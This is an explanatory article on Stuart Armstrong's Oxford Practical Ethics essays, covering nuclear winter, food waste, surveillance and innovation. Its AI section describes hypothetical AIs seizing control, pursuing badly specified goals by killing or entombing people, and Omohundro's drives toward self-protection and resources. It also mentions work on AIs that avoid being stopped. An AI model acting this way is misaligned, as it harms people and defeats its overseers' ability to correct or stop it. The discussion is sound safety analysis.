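# Stuart Armstrong's essays on the Oxford Practical Ethics blog

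## Who is Stuart Armstrong, and what did he write for the Practical Ethics blog?

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician and AI safety researcher who worked for about a decade at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. From 2012, or a little earlier, until 2014, he also wrote short essays for Practical Ethics, the public blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The essays cover nuclear winter, food waste, mass surveillance, the genes and upbringing of children, politicians' pay, innovation and population ethics (the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist). Many start from a news story or a common opinion, then defend a claim that most readers would at first reject.

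### Armstrong and the Future of Humanity Institute

Armstrong trained in pure mathematics. According to a profile by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he wrote his Oxford doctorate on the holonomy of projective and conformal Cartan geometries, a topic in the study of curved spaces, and later did research in computational biochemistry. FHI hired him in 2011 as a technical AI safety researcher, according to the institute's final report, written by his colleague Anders Sandberg (Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). By May 2014 Armstrong held a James Martin research fellowship at FHI and had published *Smarter Than Us*, a book on the rise of machine intelligence, as the podcaster Nikola Danaylov notes in introducing an interview with him (Danaylov (2014), in *Stuart Armstrong*).

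At FHI he mainly studied how to give an AI system goals that people would endorse, when people's own values are only partly defined. He worked with the AI company DeepMind on "interruptibility", or how to build a learning system that its operators can stop without teaching it to avoid being stopped. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also lists among his earlier interests comparing the large risks to humanity, negotiation theory, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and "anthropic probability", or how the fact that we exist should affect the probabilities we assign. He left FHI in 2022 to co-found Aligned AI, an Oxford company that works on AI safety.

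The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the writer James Martin. He brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study what Sandberg calls "big-picture questions for human civilization", and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. In its first years the institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI safety became a major focus around 2010, shortly before Armstrong arrived. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024.

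Much of FHI's work concerned existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss could follow a disaster with survivors, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. On the page for his TEDx talk *Existential risks and extreme opportunities*, Armstrong gives asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics and AI as examples, and adds that researchers have neglected almost all such risks.

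Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wrote for an ethics blog because of FHI's ties to the Uehiro Centre. FHI developed within and alongside the centre, which dates from 2003, and for some years the two shared offices in Littlegate House in central Oxford. FHI also wanted an audience outside universities. In 2006 it had started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which led to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI where Armstrong posted some of the same essays.

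Practical Ethics describes itself as a regular ethical analysis of news events. Researchers and staff from centres in Oxford's philosophy faculty write for it, with occasional guests, and they speak only for themselves. Armstrong has an author category on the blog, as do Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, all of FHI. The blog invites comments from readers with no background in philosophy and asks authors to answer where they can, so several of Armstrong's essays have objections and his replies underneath. According to the blog, the Uehiro Centre became the Uehiro Oxford Institute on 1 October 2024, and the blog continues under the institute.

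### The posts

Twenty-two posts are certainly Armstrong's. The blog lists them newest first but without dates, so most of the dates below are ranges. The most certain date is that of the nuclear winter essay, because a LessWrong post, *Nuclear winter a reminder*, links to it at a URL containing "2012/03". The posts on MPs' pay and the US government shutdown respond to events of July and October 2013. The dates of the other posts are inferred from their position in the list relative to these three.

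| Subject | Post | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and resources | Water, food or energy: we won't lack them | March 2012 or before |
| | Old threats never die, they fade away from our minds: nuclear winter | March 2012 |
| | The price of uncertainty: geoengineering climate change through stratospheric sulfate | March 2012 to July 2013 |
| | Blessed are the wastrels, for their surplus could save the Earth | 2014 |
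| Surveillance | Surrendering to big brother might be the least bad option | March 2012 or before |
| | How to get positive surveillance – a few ideas | October 2013 or later |
| Parents and children | Why are we not much, much, much better at parenting? | July 2013 or before |
| | State versus parental authority: morality or efficiency? | July 2013 or before |
| | In the genetic supermarket, should parents be allowed to buy? | July to October 2013 |
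| Government | When politicians are undemocratic, there's something to learn | March 2012 or before |
| | Should the government have policies to deal with fear of zombies? | March 2012 to July 2013 |
| | How will the future change your politics? | March 2012 to July 2013 |
| | Pay politicians much more | July 2013 |
| | US Congress shutsdown CDC, also other unimportant agencies | About 1 October 2013 |
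| Technology and prediction | World funds: implement free mitigations | March 2012 or before |
| | The Queen's an anachronism: another problem with predicting the future | March 2012 to July 2013 |
| | Artificial organs: "good guys" finish last to technology | March 2012 to July 2013 |
| | The times they are a changing… | March 2012 to July 2013 |
| | The innovation tree, overshadowed in the innovation forest | October 2013 or later |
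| | Innovation's low-hanging fruits: on the demand or supply sides? | October 2013 or later |
| Moral philosophy | Don't be objective about your subjectivity | March 2012 or before |
| | Embracing the "sadistic" conclusion | October 2013 or later |

The list is probably missing a few posts, most likely from the months before the 2013 parenting essays. The blog's indexes are inconsistent, since the category *Stuart Armstrong's Posts* covers his later essays, while a separate tag with his name leads only to the first surveillance essay. Any count therefore covers only these twenty-two posts.

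None of these posts is about anthropic reasoning (reasoning about what follows from the fact that one exists and observes the world from a particular place in it). One, *World funds*, is about AI, but it discusses the economic effects of machines that make human workers obsolete, not the safety of the machines. A reader might easily credit Armstrong with *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a Practical Ethics post about newspaper coverage of a new Cambridge project on existential risk, but Sandberg wrote it.

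Armstrong cross-posted both innovation essays to LessWrong, where the nuclear winter essay, *Old threats never die, they fade away from our minds*, was also linked and discussed. The food waste essay first appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public.

### Politics, prediction and the Queen

The posts on government are the most closely tied to current events. In July 2013 the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority, which sets the pay of British members of Parliament, proposed raising their salary by about 11 per cent, from £66,396 to £74,000. Armstrong called this "a stupid idea" because the rise was far too small. He pointed out that companies and even most charities accept that good recruits cost money. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since an employer picks the ablest applicant, while parties and voters often pick MPs for other qualities.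 Higher pay could attract a wider range of candidates without improving how parties and voters choose among them.

Armstrong's post on the US government shutdown is sarcastic from the title on. As the government prepared to suspend many agencies, including the Center for Disease Control, Congress exempted military salaries, and Armstrong congratulated it on its wisdom. His underlying complaint, which runs through his work on existential risk, is that governments protect themselves against familiar enemies much more readily than against epidemics.

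Another post takes up a joke by the comedian Dara Ó Briain, who mocked politicians for responding to fear of crime while crime itself was falling, since nobody makes policy for the fear of zombies. Armstrong asks seriously whether a government should do so if enough voters wanted it, even though zombies do not exist. His question is whether a democracy should spend public money on a public fear of something imaginary. An earlier post considers the opposite case, in which politicians defy the polls, and suggests that we can learn something when they do, as when they bail out banks or refuse referendums on the European Union.

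*How will the future change your politics?* sketches futures in which a person with fixed values would have to change sides. Armstrong starts two of them from the same assumption, that trade barriers and transaction costs vanish. In one, everyone buys from the same few stars, automation pushes most people's earnings below what it costs to keep them alive, and only a large, over-regulating state can save them. In the other, markets split into countless small niches, everyone finds a buyer, and government is always too slow to help. The same assumption can thus lead to either politics, depending on the factual question of whether buyers crowd together or spread out, which a person's values can't answer.

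Armstrong also has a general view about which remedies for social problems last. His post on artificial organs ranks three kinds of remedy from worst to best: appeals to people's goodness, better institutions, and new technology. Countries that relied on volunteers had too few organs for transplant. An opt-out system, which treats everyone as a donor unless they refuse, raised the numbers a good deal, and cheap artificial organs would end the shortage. Armstrong doesn't dismiss moral persuasion, but he thinks a change in attitudes tends to last only once it has led to a change in institutions or technology, and he gives slavery as an example. The ranking fits organs well because artificial ones, if they work, remove the need for anyone's cooperation, but it fits less well when the technology itself needs to be governed.

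One post is about moral philosophy. While trying to interest people in existential risks, Armstrong heard someone reason that morality is only a social convention, so torture is not wrong. He thinks people who talk this way have made their ethics subjective but not their meta-ethics, their view of what ethics is. They still assume that only an objective morality could give anyone a reason to act, so when they decide there is none, they conclude that everything is permitted. Someone who also dropped that assumption could still oppose torture without believing in an objective morality.

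The essay on the Queen is nearer to his professional work on forecasting. Armstrong grants that the monarchy is useful because it draws tourists, keeps up links with former colonies and gives national feeling a harmless focus. But nobody setting out to meet those needs would have proposed an unelected hereditary figurehead. The monarchy survives because it already existed, adapted to the society around it, and would take great effort to replace. This is a problem for anyone who predicts the future by asking which tool would do each job best, because existing tools have an advantage unrelated to how good they are.

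### A world with only the CD

The two innovation essays rest on a related idea, that a tool's worth depends on which other tools are available. They also show Armstrong's method most plainly. *The innovation tree, overshadowed in the innovation forest* begins with four pessimists about innovation. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that humanity has already picked the low-hanging fruit, and the economist Robert Gordon that "six headwinds" will slow growth. The chess champion Garry Kasparov and the investor Peter Thiel blamed a fear of risk. Armstrong cheerfully declines to answer them with "something as practical and useful as actual data" and offers a thought experiment instead.

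Armstrong imagines a world in which technological innovation stopped around 1945, except for the compact disc and the machines that play and record it. He suggests that some decades later the CD would dominate society. People would use it for music, as they did in our world, and for much else, and historians would rank it among the great inventions. In our world it looks minor because television, the Walkman, the video recorder, the laptop and the mobile phone each did part of what it could have done. He infers that we may underrate innovation because we have so much of it.

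Armstrong is right that asking what we would miss today gives too low a figure for an invention with close substitutes, but his own test gives too high a total when applied to more than one invention. If two devices each bring recorded music into the home, a service worth 10 units to a household, then a household that owns both loses nothing by losing one. The first test therefore gives each device a value of 0. Economists know this effect from the old puzzle of why water is cheaper than diamonds. Armstrong's test instead measures what a household that owns neither device gains by acquiring one, which is 10. Applied to both devices, it gives a total of 20, although a household that has both is only 10 better off.

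So the CD world is a weak reply to Cowen and Gordon, who worry about the total gain in living standards. If most new inventions duplicate what older ones already do, living standards will rise slowly however clever the inventions are. The thought experiment is a reason to think that inventors may be as productive as ever, but not that living standards are rising any faster.

The inference also assumes that inventions replace one another, but many depend on one another instead. A CD player needs a laser and cheap digital circuits, neither of which existed in 1945, so a world with the CD would need other new technologies too. For inventions like these, the error is reversed. Removing the laser from the present world would also remove optical discs, fibre-optic cables and much of modern surgery, so the laser would seem to have produced all their value by itself. Armstrong makes a smaller mistake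 in the follow-up essay, where he includes radio, cinema and the landline telephone among the technologies that hide the CD's importance. All three were in wide use before 1945 and would still compete with the CD in his imagined world.

That follow-up, *Innovation's low-hanging fruits*, nevertheless makes a better argument. Armstrong reasons that if so many inventions overlap, there must be many more inventions than purposes for them. He accepts Cowen's remark that the internet is less innovative than the flushing toilet, and asks readers whether they would rather live without toilets or without YouTube. The low-hanging fruit may then be on the demand side, because people met their most pressing needs first and left later inventors, who were no less talented, with smaller ones. This claim is more precise than the one about the CD, and evidence could count against it. A cure for dementia,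 for example, would meet a large and long-neglected need, which would show that important purposes had not run out and that inventors had lacked the means to serve them.

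## What did he tell general readers about threats to human survival, including AI?

Two of Armstrong's Practical Ethics essays deal with disasters as large as those he studies professionally. In one, he warns that nuclear winter, the years of cold that could follow when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, is still a danger although most people have forgotten it. In the other, he argues that the food we waste is a hidden reserve against catastrophe. His one blog post on AI concerns the economy, and he made his case about the dangers of AI in a book, interviews and articles instead.

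### Nuclear winter

In part of his March 2012 essay for Practical Ethics, Armstrong complains that research on nuclear winter was neglected. In 1983, scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and chill the whole planet. Earlier estimates had put the death toll of an all-out war at 200 to 500 million, but according to Armstrong, the new work raised the possibility of human extinction. Critics replied, according to the web page *Nuclear winter*, that burning cities would produce too little soot and that rain would remove nearly all of it on the way up. Governments could have used their huge defence budgets to find out who was right, but only a handful of papers appeared in over twenty years, and people were left with a vague sense that somebody had disproved the idea.

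A proper follow-up in 2007 used better computers, models and observations. Its most likely outcome for a full-scale war was a fall of 7 to 8°C in average surface temperature, lasting for years, with 4°C of cooling remaining after a decade. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder at the depth of the last ice age. Much of Eurasia would cool by more than 30°C, rain and snow would halve, and most of the ozone layer would disappear. Armstrong concluded that "the initial fear was right". That is a fair judgement of the danger, although the forecast had changed a good deal. Calculations from the early 1980s gave a cooling of 15 to 20°C that came on fast and passed fairly soon, while the 2007 models gave a milder cooling that lasts much longer.

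The cooling comes from the smoke of fires the bombs start, and its effect depends on how high the smoke rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins at roughly 12 kilometres, there is almost no rain, so soot can stay for years, and sunlight heats the black particles and lifts them higher still. Few fires push much smoke to that height, but a firestorm can. When a large, densely built area burns all at once, the rising hot air pulls in wind that feeds the fire. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not, probably because the bomb missed its target there and the city is hilly. One LessWrong reader objected that a big Australian bushfire releases more energy than all the world's warheads without cooling the planet. Even if that is right, the cooling depends on how much soot from burning cities gets high enough, not on the energy the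 warheads release.

Armstrong's test case is Kuwait, where hundreds of oil wells burned in 1991. Sagan predicted something like a nuclear winter, but the climate models correctly predicted that the smoke would stay low. The damage nearby was severe, but the smoke never reached the stratosphere and the world did not cool. Armstrong points out that the same models predict that smoke from burning cities would reach the stratosphere. Kuwait shows that the models don't exaggerate the effects of every fire. It is weaker evidence that they are right about cities, because the smoke in Kuwait stayed low and nobody has been able to test the models on a hundred firestorms.

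Armstrong found a smaller war more worrying. The 2007 researchers also modelled 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's arsenal, falling on cities in India and Pakistan. The models predicted a small nuclear winter lasting about a decade. Even England, which the sea protects, would cool by about 2°C and lose a sixth of its sunlight and a month of its growing season. Armstrong expected worldwide famine and a collapse of trade. Alan Robock, one of the scientists behind the 2007 studies, was still giving the same warning in 2016. He told the Future of Life Institute's *X risk news of the week* that a war using less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenal could starve a billion people.

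Scientists now disagree most about this smaller war. A team at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same 100 bombs and found that very little soot would reach the stratosphere. Robock's group at Rutgers University disputed the result. The Los Alamos team had simulated only dry smoke. When water vapour condenses in a rising plume, it releases heat that drives the plume higher, as in a thundercloud. A later study, *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found that soot gets there once relative humidity is about 50 per cent or more, as it is in most of the world for most of the year. That makes the Los Alamos result much weaker evidence, but it is still unclear how much fuel the cities contain and how many of the bombs would start firestorms.

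The case is stronger for a large war, because modern warheads are far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb and would set much larger areas alight. The size of the effect remains very uncertain. In 2022 the Rutgers group estimated that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons would kill 360 million people directly and produce 150 million tonnes of soot, causing 12 to 16°C of cooling. A more cautious estimate for a war between Russia and NATO is 20 to 50 million tonnes of soot and 2 to 6°C of cooling, which would still ruin harvests across much of the world.

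Armstrong revised his boldest claim, "the complete extinction of the human race", after a reader named Carl challenged it in the comments. Carl pointed out that the scientists Armstrong cited thought extinction quite unlikely, and that our ancestors had lived through ice ages and the huge eruption of the Toba volcano with far less technology. Armstrong agreed that he should have been clearer, and added a note saying the danger was that society would collapse and survivors would scatter into small, vulnerable groups, which might not withstand further setbacks or ever rebuild a technological civilisation.

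The correction is short but seriously weakens the essay. Climate models can estimate temperatures but not whether scattered survivors would recover, so the evidence he had quoted no longer supported the claim about extinction, leaving only guesswork. Another reader noted that survivors would have to rebuild without easily reached fossil fuels, though with useful tools and knowledge left over from our time. A LessWrong reader put the chance of a permanent collapse after a nuclear winter at 1 to 10 per cent. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the corrected version, arguing that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, for example through the release of biological weapons or the end of international cooperation. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review from 2025, is similarly guarded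 about the whole subject: extinction may seem unlikely, but nobody can rule it out.

The essay ends with a call to action. Armstrong thought that reducing the risk of nuclear war was probably a better use of resources than the most efficient charities, though he admitted that "the numbers are hard to estimate". He did not estimate the probability of a war or how much a donor or voter could lower it, and the comparison needs both. He also regretted that there was no effective charity for this cause to donate to, and a reader replied with a list of several, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Another reader doubted that talk of the end of the world would move politicians, arguing that they fear losing elections and so might worry more about a disaster that left angry voters alive.

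### Wasted food as a reserve

Most deaths in a nuclear winter would come from hunger, and Armstrong wrote about food in a 2014 essay, *Blessed are the wastrels, for their surplus could save the Earth*. He calls food waste a moral tragedy but suggests that it might save the species. Competition rewards efficiency, so a company that holds reserves, keeps flexible factories and trains its workers for emergencies loses customers to rivals with lower costs. Firms can absorb small, frequent disasters, but few prepare for one that comes once a century. Because specialised firms depend on one another, a disaster only slightly too large for some of them could bring down the rest.

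Armstrong argues that waste provides slack in a crisis, which efficient systems lack. He says that more than half of the world's food goes to waste, and that shoppers in Europe and the United States throw away half of what they buy. In a crisis, people could eat less meat and preserve what they now discard. He thinks that if a plague destroyed half of all food production, the rest could still feed most of the people we feed today. He counts only waste that people could quickly reduce, such as misshapen vegetables that are rejected, and leaves out losses to insects. He sees similar slack in organic farms, luxury factories and half-empty trains.

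The arithmetic is roughly right. Suppose farms produce 100 units of food, and people eat 50 and waste 50. If a disaster halves production and people halve the share they waste, they will eat 37.5 units, or three quarters of what they ate before. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has put waste at closer to a third, in which case people would eat about 62 per cent of what they ate before. Eating less meat would make more food available, because animals consume much more food energy than they provide.

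But cutting waste only stretches what farmers can still grow, since food already thrown away can't be recovered. It could help substantially after the smaller war in Armstrong's earlier essay, which shortens the growing season, but could do little after the larger one, in which most farmland in the northern hemisphere freezes. Much of the waste is also in European and American kitchens, far from the people who would go hungry first, and moving food to them would require the trade networks that he expected to collapse. Even if trade survived, rich buyers could keep feeding grain to cattle while poorer countries starved.

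Armstrong concedes that planned reserves would be a better protection, but he doubts they would last. A stockpile is a visible expense that nobody defends, and it can be spent "at the stroke of a politician's pen", whereas farm lobbies and rich customers support wasteful farming. This is the best argument in the essay, although one of his own examples counts against it. He cites a standing army as the ultimate case of useful inefficiency, but an army is a planned reserve that governments have paid for over centuries, partly because soldiers and arms makers defend its budget. A food reserve could similarly gain defenders if farmers earned money by supplying it.

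### The public case about AI

Humans control the planet because they are more intelligent than other animals, many of which are stronger. Armstrong (2014) argues in *Smarter than us* that machines more intelligent than people would therefore take over steering civilisation. In an interview with The Next Web, *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), he dismissed the robots of the *Terminator* films as "basically just armoured bears". He worried more about a machine that surpassed people at politics, economics and research, and that anyone could copy. If a hundred copies of a human-level AI were trained in a hundred professions, and each was then copied a hundred times, there would be ten thousand skilled workers, perhaps within a week.

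Armstrong argued that such a machine would be dangerous because it would be powerful and because giving it a safe goal is extremely hard. He imagined a very intelligent program whose only aim is to keep viruses out of email. Killing everyone and shutting down every computer would stop all email and so achieve that aim perfectly. If its programmers added a rule to keep people alive, the program might seal everyone in concrete bunkers ten kilometres underground, on feeding drips, because any other arrangement carries a higher risk of death. To prevent such results, programmers would need to describe a good human life and what a machine must leave alone.

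By 2014 Armstrong had fully accepted the correction to his nuclear winter essay. He told The Next Web that a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter might kill 90 or 95 per cent of humanity, or 99 per cent in extreme scenarios, but that extinction was very hard to reach from there. He said a hostile AI that had killed 95 per cent would go on to kill the rest. FHI had ranked the two dangers in the same way in *Mini advent calendar of Xrisks*, a series of short posts from December 2012. FHI rated how well nuclear war was understood as "medium-high" and AI as "very low", and thought AI was likely to cause total extinction if it went wrong.

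When Armstrong linked the nuclear winter essay on LessWrong, he remarked that AI could go badly wrong but could also help with the other existential risks. This makes it harder to say how quickly AI should be built, because every year without its help is another year in which a nuclear war might happen, but building it sooner leaves less time to make it safe. He didn't say how to weigh these risks against each other.

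### How good are predictions about AI?

Armstrong's most careful work on the subject from these years is about other people's forecasts. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) set out a method for judging them. They first restate a prediction so that events could prove it false, then look for hidden assumptions and evidence, and finally ask how much still depends on the expert's word. For forecasts that extend a trend, they also ask whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, passes this test, but the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of the next great economic revolution from the dates of earlier ones fails, because the industrial revolution could easily have come later if Europe had lacked coal.

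Forecasts of when AI would arrive had a poor record. Researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, and 95 of them gave a date for its arrival. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts', so expertise made no visible difference. More than a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Armstrong and colleagues had a good explanation. Experts develop sound judgement when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting the first human-level AI gets that practice.

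Two of their five case studies show how hard it was to know whom to trust. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, were the best experts available and had a careful plan, but they were badly wrong to expect significant advances in a single summer. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, mocked the field and correctly foresaw many of its difficulties, including the ambiguity of language, but he also wrongly suggested that computers were close to their limits. A sensible reader at the time would have had good reason to trust the experts over him.

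The study of the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the most quantitative. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements he made in 1999 about the world of 2009, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and his colleagues thought this impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model, which extended the growth of computing power, deserved more trust than his judgement. Armstrong had drawn the same lesson from the story of Sagan and the Kuwaiti oil fires. In the nuclear winter essay, though, he did not examine the models' own assumptions, and the Los Alamos dispute was about one of them, the moisture in the smoke.

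Armstrong was also more guarded in the paper than in the interview about what an AI would do. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and his colleagues accepted that such drives could emerge, but wrote that further assumptions were needed to claim that they very probably would. They gave people as a possible counterexample, since many of them turn down power and money. Two months earlier, Armstrong had told an interviewer, without any of these qualifications, that "kill all humans" was a desirable outcome for very many possible goals. The paper does make one weak argument of its own for the danger. It treats critics' repeated failure to explain the danger away as evidence that the danger is real, but the people who found the flaws in the critics' proposals were the ones who had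 issued the warnings.

Another reason for the paper's caution about dates is that planners can schedule hard work fairly well but not insight. As an example, Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone would predict when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and suggested that building AI might be as hard. They also judged that machines had still not mastered the tasks on the Dartmouth list, such as using language and forming abstractions. That judgement is now out of date, since AI systems converse fluently and often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

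The usual guess of 15 to 25 years looks better now than it did in 2014, since in 2010 it meant 2025 to 2035. But in 1960 the same guess meant 1975 to 1985. Forecasters who always give the same answer will be right eventually, so their success is little evidence that their method works.

Armstrong told The Next Web that programmed AI might be centuries away, and that the timetable for copying a human brain into a computer was "a lot more solid". In the same interview, he said that AI might arrive within five years if a researcher hit on roughly the right algorithm, trained it on plenty of data and found that it generalised well. Programmed AI came well before brain copying, and today's systems learn in much the way he described, although they improved over years rather than all at once.

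In *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?*, Armstrong (2015) treated this uncertainty as a reason to act. Because forecasters are so often overconfident, he argued, it would be absurd to put the probability that AI is a serious danger below 10 per cent or above 90, and 10 per cent is ample reason to work on the problem. The lower limit doesn't follow from the forecasting record, because bad guesses about when AI will arrive are weak evidence of how dangerous it will be. Ignorance also can't justify a minimum of 10 per cent for every poorly understood threat, since humanity can't have a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed by each of twenty different things. The limit needs support from his other arguments, about the power that intelligence brings and the difficulty of programming human values.

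He also offered a much lower threshold, writing that even a 0.001 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 700,000 expected deaths. The correct figure is 70,000, given about seven billion people alive, which is still enough to justify some research. Armstrong added that people who claim only a 0.001 probability of being wrong turn out to be wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so anyone who calls AI safe needs very strong evidence. In his earlier nuclear winter essay, by contrast, he asked for readers' votes and effort without giving a probability.

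## What did he argue about mass surveillance and parents' choices for their children?

In his essays on surveillance and children, Armstrong asked how much other people should be allowed to know about us and decide for us. He was more willing than most of his readers to give up privacy, and he saw little reason to let parents choose their children's genes. His argument about genes relied partly on the idea that people know their own preferences better than anyone else does. A few years later, he co-wrote a mathematical paper on how hard it is for an outsider to work out a person's preferences.

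### The case for an early surrender

*Surrendering to big brother might be the least bad option*, from early 2012, is only four paragraphs long. The argument has four premises:

1. Technology will soon be able to end most blue-collar crime, such as mugging and burglary. Cameras everywhere could do it. So could drugs or brain surgery that remove criminal urges, early detection of likely offenders, mass manipulation of attitudes, or a life in which people meet only through screens.
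2. Politicians will find it extremely hard to refuse a method that works, because voters go on fearing crime even while crime falls.
3. Surveillance is the least unpleasant method. Cameras watch everyone alike, leave people's motives alone and let them keep meeting in person.
4. People who accept surveillance early can bargain. They can fight harder against the other methods and influence how the state uses its cameras.

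Armstrong concludes that if opponents can't keep out all of these methods, they should give way on surveillance, and soon.

He suggests asking for two safeguards in return. One is "360 degree transparency", under which citizens watch their rulers as closely as the rulers watch them. The other is to treat recordings like electronic medical records, which officials may open only in specific circumstances. The police could then search the footage of a street after a burglary, but officers couldn't browse it out of boredom.

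The first reader to comment thought that what counts as a crime matters most, since a transparent society might be quite comfortable if it were tolerant, but an intolerant one could enforce any stifling rule it liked. Armstrong didn't reply to this comment, but he did reply to a reader who doubted that voters would choose total surveillance over a little crime. He pointed to Britain, where cameras had spread for decades and their most successful opponents argued that cameras don't work, not that they violate civil rights. The reader replied that those cameras covered public places, and that people would feel differently about cameras in their bedrooms. Armstrong called this a good point and allowed that the public might accept cameras only outside the home, where they could still catch most of the crimes people worry about, apart from rape.

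Other objections got no reply. One reader asked about changing rooms in clothes shops, where thieves hide stolen goods, and feared that camera operators would use the cameras to stalk people. Another disputed the claim that cameras watch everyone alike, saying that the authorities in Birmingham had had to remove cameras aimed at areas where many Muslims and Asians lived, because the scheme was discriminatory.

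The weakest premise is the one about bargaining. Armstrong says that politicians give in to the fear of crime, and that this fear persists even as crime falls. If both are true, cameras that prevented nine tenths of street crime would not end the demand for harsher methods. In the comments he describes how that demand would survive. Reporters would interview the photogenic family of a murdered girl, and viewers would hear that a "no violence" drug in the water supply would have saved her. Cameras in public places would still miss many such crimes, so people who had accepted surveillance would soon have to fight the harsher methods too, against a state that could now watch them organise.

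The premise that surveillance does not affect people's motives is also doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* points out that people who know they are being watched tend to conform, and they lose the chance to show that they would have behaved well unobserved.

### The benefits, and how to get them

In *Life in the fishbowl* (2013), an essay for the online magazine Aeon, Armstrong described how total surveillance could benefit people. An excerpt on Gizmodo opens with someone walking down a dark alley while large drunks shout behind them. The walker feels safe because software would recognise an assault as it happened and the police would arrive within minutes. Armstrong wrote that bribery and police brutality would become risky. Children whose parents abuse them, or workers whose managers force them into unpaid overtime, could use the recordings years later,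 once they were out of the abuser's power.

Armstrong thought the greatest benefit of mass surveillance would be protection against global disasters. Surveillance could detect a pandemic in its first days, so that doctors could isolate a few people instead of closing airports, or it could catch someone making one. He also expected the police to need fewer powers to search and question people on suspicion, because recordings would settle most questions of guilt. That is probably too hopeful, since a government can keep powers it no longer needs. Armstrong wrote that he would never argue the benefits outweigh the harms, only that people should know what to demand if surveillance comes anyway.

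*How to get positive surveillance* was his response to critics who complained that he hadn't explained how anyone could secure these benefits. He advised readers not to trust privacy laws, to find out who is using their data instead of trying to hide it, and to record their own lives so that nobody can distort them. He wanted people to film everything the police do, press for freedom of information, and watch governments for signs of totalitarianism. He also wanted cameras in company boardrooms, more rights for shareholders, and many private groups running surveillance of their own. He proposed ending the war on drugs, enforcing the remaining laws consistently, and putting almost all recordings online. He thought people would also have to become more tolerant of each other's oddities. David Brin, the writer whose idea of a "transparent society" Armstrong had borrowed, commented that we already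 value eccentricity enough for openness to work.

By this point Armstrong had dropped one of his 2012 safeguards, sealing recordings like medical records, because recordings can't be both sealed and put online. Sealing depends on privacy laws, and he thought such laws had completely failed to restrain the US National Security Agency. But his new plan has the same weakness. Citizens can learn who has read their data only if the readers keep honest logs, and the government he distrusts would have to make its own agencies keep them.

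Armstrong's demand for consistent enforcement has a different flaw. He reasoned that a society should repeal any law it can't bear to enforce every time. This works for laws most people break, such as speed limits, because the majority would soon insist on changing them, but it fails when only a minority breaks the law. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018), gives the example of gay relationships, which moved slowly from illegal to accepted. Gay people first had to meet and organise in private, while the law still forbade it. Consistent enforcement would have stopped them at the start, and most voters of the time would easily have tolerated that enforcement.

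### Has smarter software made cameras work?

In his 2012 comments, Armstrong granted that cameras had done little to reduce crime but thought they probably would reduce it with "smarter incident recognition software". Police in London now use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. It recognises people rather than incidents, so it tests his prediction only indirectly.

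The results so far are mixed. The Metropolitan Police ran fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The force also reported 10.5 per cent less crime in the area than a year earlier, according to *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The ministry gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, so some of that fall might have happened anyway. A British Transport Police trial went much worse, scanning over half a million faces and producing one false match and no arrests, according to Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026).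 Even the Croydon results fall far short of the near-perfect deterrence described in the Aeon essay.

Incidents are harder for software to recognise than faces on a list, because the same shove can be an assault, a joke or a rescue. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, draw a similar contrast between identifying a knife from a catalogue and describing what happened in a police video, where even the right answer is an interpretation. They also show why Armstrong's plan to film the police needs such software. In a year-long London trial, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video on uniform cameras, and prosecutors often couldn't view it. One person watching eight hours every working day would need more than six years to watch it all.

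The Birmingham objection has held up well. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that even unbiased facial recognition software can burden minorities, depending on where police use it. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour could also pick up the prejudices of the people who labelled its training videos. Police in the United States also use facial recognition to identify suspects from still images, and *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites at least seven confirmed misidentifications there, six of which led to wrongful accusations against Black people.

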